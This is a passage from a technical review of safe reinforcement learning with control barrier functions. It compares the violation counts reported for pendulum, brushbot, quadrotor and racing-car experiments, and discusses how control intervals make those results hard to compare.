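h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

The designer writes the function B, which is close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at every unsafe state. At the starting state s₀, h is therefore about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31. At an unsafe state, h is always negative because the logarithm is positive. These two requirements for a certificate hold whatever the network has learned.

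Training has to secure the remaining condition, which is that the policy must lead from every state with h ≥ 0 to another state with h ≥ 0. This discrete-time condition doesn't limit how much h may fall in one step, as long as it stays nonnegative. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and all of them must satisfy h ≥ 0. An algorithm searches the states with h ≥ 0 for those with the worst predicted outcomes, and training then adjusts the network to correct them.

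To explore, the agent samples several actions from a noisy version of its policy and executes one whose predicted outcomes all stay in the certified set. If none qualifies, it follows the certified policy. The new data improve the model, so the certified set can be larger in the next round.

Luo and Ma report zero violations on simulated tasks with two to four state variables. In one task, the agent has to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees, so the best behaviour is next to the safety boundary. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to achieve decent rewards on these tasks, and at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on an inverted pendulum. But those methods learn what is unsafe only from violations, so they could not have avoided violations entirely.

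The result is experimental, and Luo and Ma state that they don't aim for a formal guarantee of the whole method. The search for bad states may miss one, and the network's uncertainty estimate may be wrong. The theory also assumes that the true next state always lies in the predicted set, which a 95 per cent interval at each step doesn't guarantee.

### Training on real machines

Ohnishi and colleagues trained their brushbot with a discrete-time barrier condition and no initial model, data or simulator. The robot had to stay in a square 2.4 metres wide. Cameras measured its position every 0.3 seconds, which was also the control interval. It explored with random actions for 300 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, while the algorithm learned the dynamics and updated the policy every 50 seconds.

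The robot stayed in the square most of the time, and when it left, it returned before going far. After training, the learned policy drove it to the centre within 16 decisions, or about five seconds, and brought it back when the experimenters pushed it away.

Ohnishi and colleagues plot the barrier values but don't count the violations, and some negative values may not mean that the robot left the square. Each barrier subtracts up to about 31 centimetres from the robot's distance to the edge when the robot faces that edge, so a robot 25 centimetres inside the square and pointing straight outwards has a barrier value of about −0.06. The algorithm also deliberately violated the barrier condition whenever it detected that the robot was stuck, and forced the robot to turn inwards.

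A simulation tested recovery more directly. A quadrotor explored for 20 seconds, then its thrust became five times as strong for the same command. The adaptive model brought it back to the safe set. A Gaussian process that still gave weight to the old data seemed to approach the set only slowly. Such a test measures how a filter behaves after its model becomes wrong, which a run without violations can't show.

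Kalaria and colleagues trained a small racing car to drive back and forth between two points in a square arena 4.2 metres wide, with a circular hazard of radius 0.8 metres in the middle. The filter used a continuous-time barrier condition, with a learned residual model and a disturbance observer. Because the battery didn't last long enough to train from scratch, they first trained a policy in a simulator to reach the goal without hitting the walls. They added the hazard only for training on the real car, which lasted ten minutes for each method.

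Without a filter, the car violated the constraints for an average of 146.1 time steps per trip. A filter with only the residual model reduced this to 7.33, one with only the observer to 2.60, and one with both to 2.07. The filtered cars were also faster, taking about 3.4 seconds per trip in the last five minutes, compared with 5.4 for the unfiltered car.

The gap between 146.1 and any of the filtered results is far too large to dismiss. The difference between 2.60 and 2.07 is weak evidence because it comes from one ten-minute run per method, with no measure of spread. Even the best result would mean about 370 time steps in violation over ten minutes, or about 180 trips at 3.4 seconds each.

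Kalaria and colleagues also trained simulated robots in Safety Gym with model errors of 50 per cent and a changing wind. The learning algorithm's target was at most 25 violating steps per 2,000-step episode. The results show which filter allowed the most reward with that target, so they aren't evidence of zero violations.

### The experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments that used a fixed barrier function and learned or estimated part of the dynamics during training. "Not stated" means the main paper doesn't give the item. Some papers refer to an appendix or extended version for further settings.

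| System | Barrier condition | Source of the model | Control interval | Integrator | Violations counted | Runs | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Cheng and colleagues | Discrete-time | Nominal model and Gaussian process | Not stated; 0.05 s in the Gym task | Semi-implicit Euler | At each decision | Not stated | None |
| Five cars, Cheng and colleagues | Discrete-time | Nominal model and Gaussian process | Not stated | Not stated | Smallest gap per episode; instants not stated | Not stated | None |
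| Wheeled robot and five cars, Emam and colleagues | Continuous-time | Nominal model and Gaussian process | Not stated | Explicit Euler | Not stated | 10 per method | None |
| Wheeled robot, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan | Continuous-time | Nominal model and observer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 for learning curves | None |
| Quadrotor, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan | Continuous-time | Nominal model and observer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 for learning curves | 15.8% in the first 500 episodes, 0% in the last 500 |
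| Brushbot, Ohnishi and colleagues | Discrete-time | Learned from scratch | 0.3 s | None (hardware) | Every 0.3 s | 1 shown | Some; number not stated |
| Racing car, Kalaria and colleagues | Continuous-time | Nominal model, neural network and observer | Not stated | None (hardware) | At each time step; length not stated | One 10-minute run per method | 2.07 time steps per trip |

The missing time-step lengths make the violations hard to compare. At 50 steps per second, 2.07 time steps would be about 0.04 seconds. At 10 steps per second, they would be about 0.2 seconds, long enough for a car at 2 metres per second to travel 40 centimetres. The units also differ, because the predictive-filter study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the share of training steps that violated a limit, which was 0.22 per cent. With 250 steps in a full episode, that averages about half a step per episode,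 which could mean one brief violation in every second episode or a long one in every fiftieth.

No experiment in the table has reported results for the same task at more than one control interval. Ohnishi and colleagues give two intervals, 0.02 seconds for the simulated quadrotor and 0.3 seconds for the brushbot, but the machines and filter settings also differ. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig ran a filter at 10,000 and 100 times per second on the same simulated mass, but without a learning agent, so their results don't show how the interval affects a policy that explores and changes during training.

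A training experiment could isolate the effect of Δt by varying it while keeping the task, the learning algorithm and the physics step the same. The decay parameter η would also have to change to keep the continuous-time rate α the same. For example, the brushbot used η = 0.1 with an interval of 0.3 seconds, so an interval of 0.1 seconds would require an η of about 0.035.
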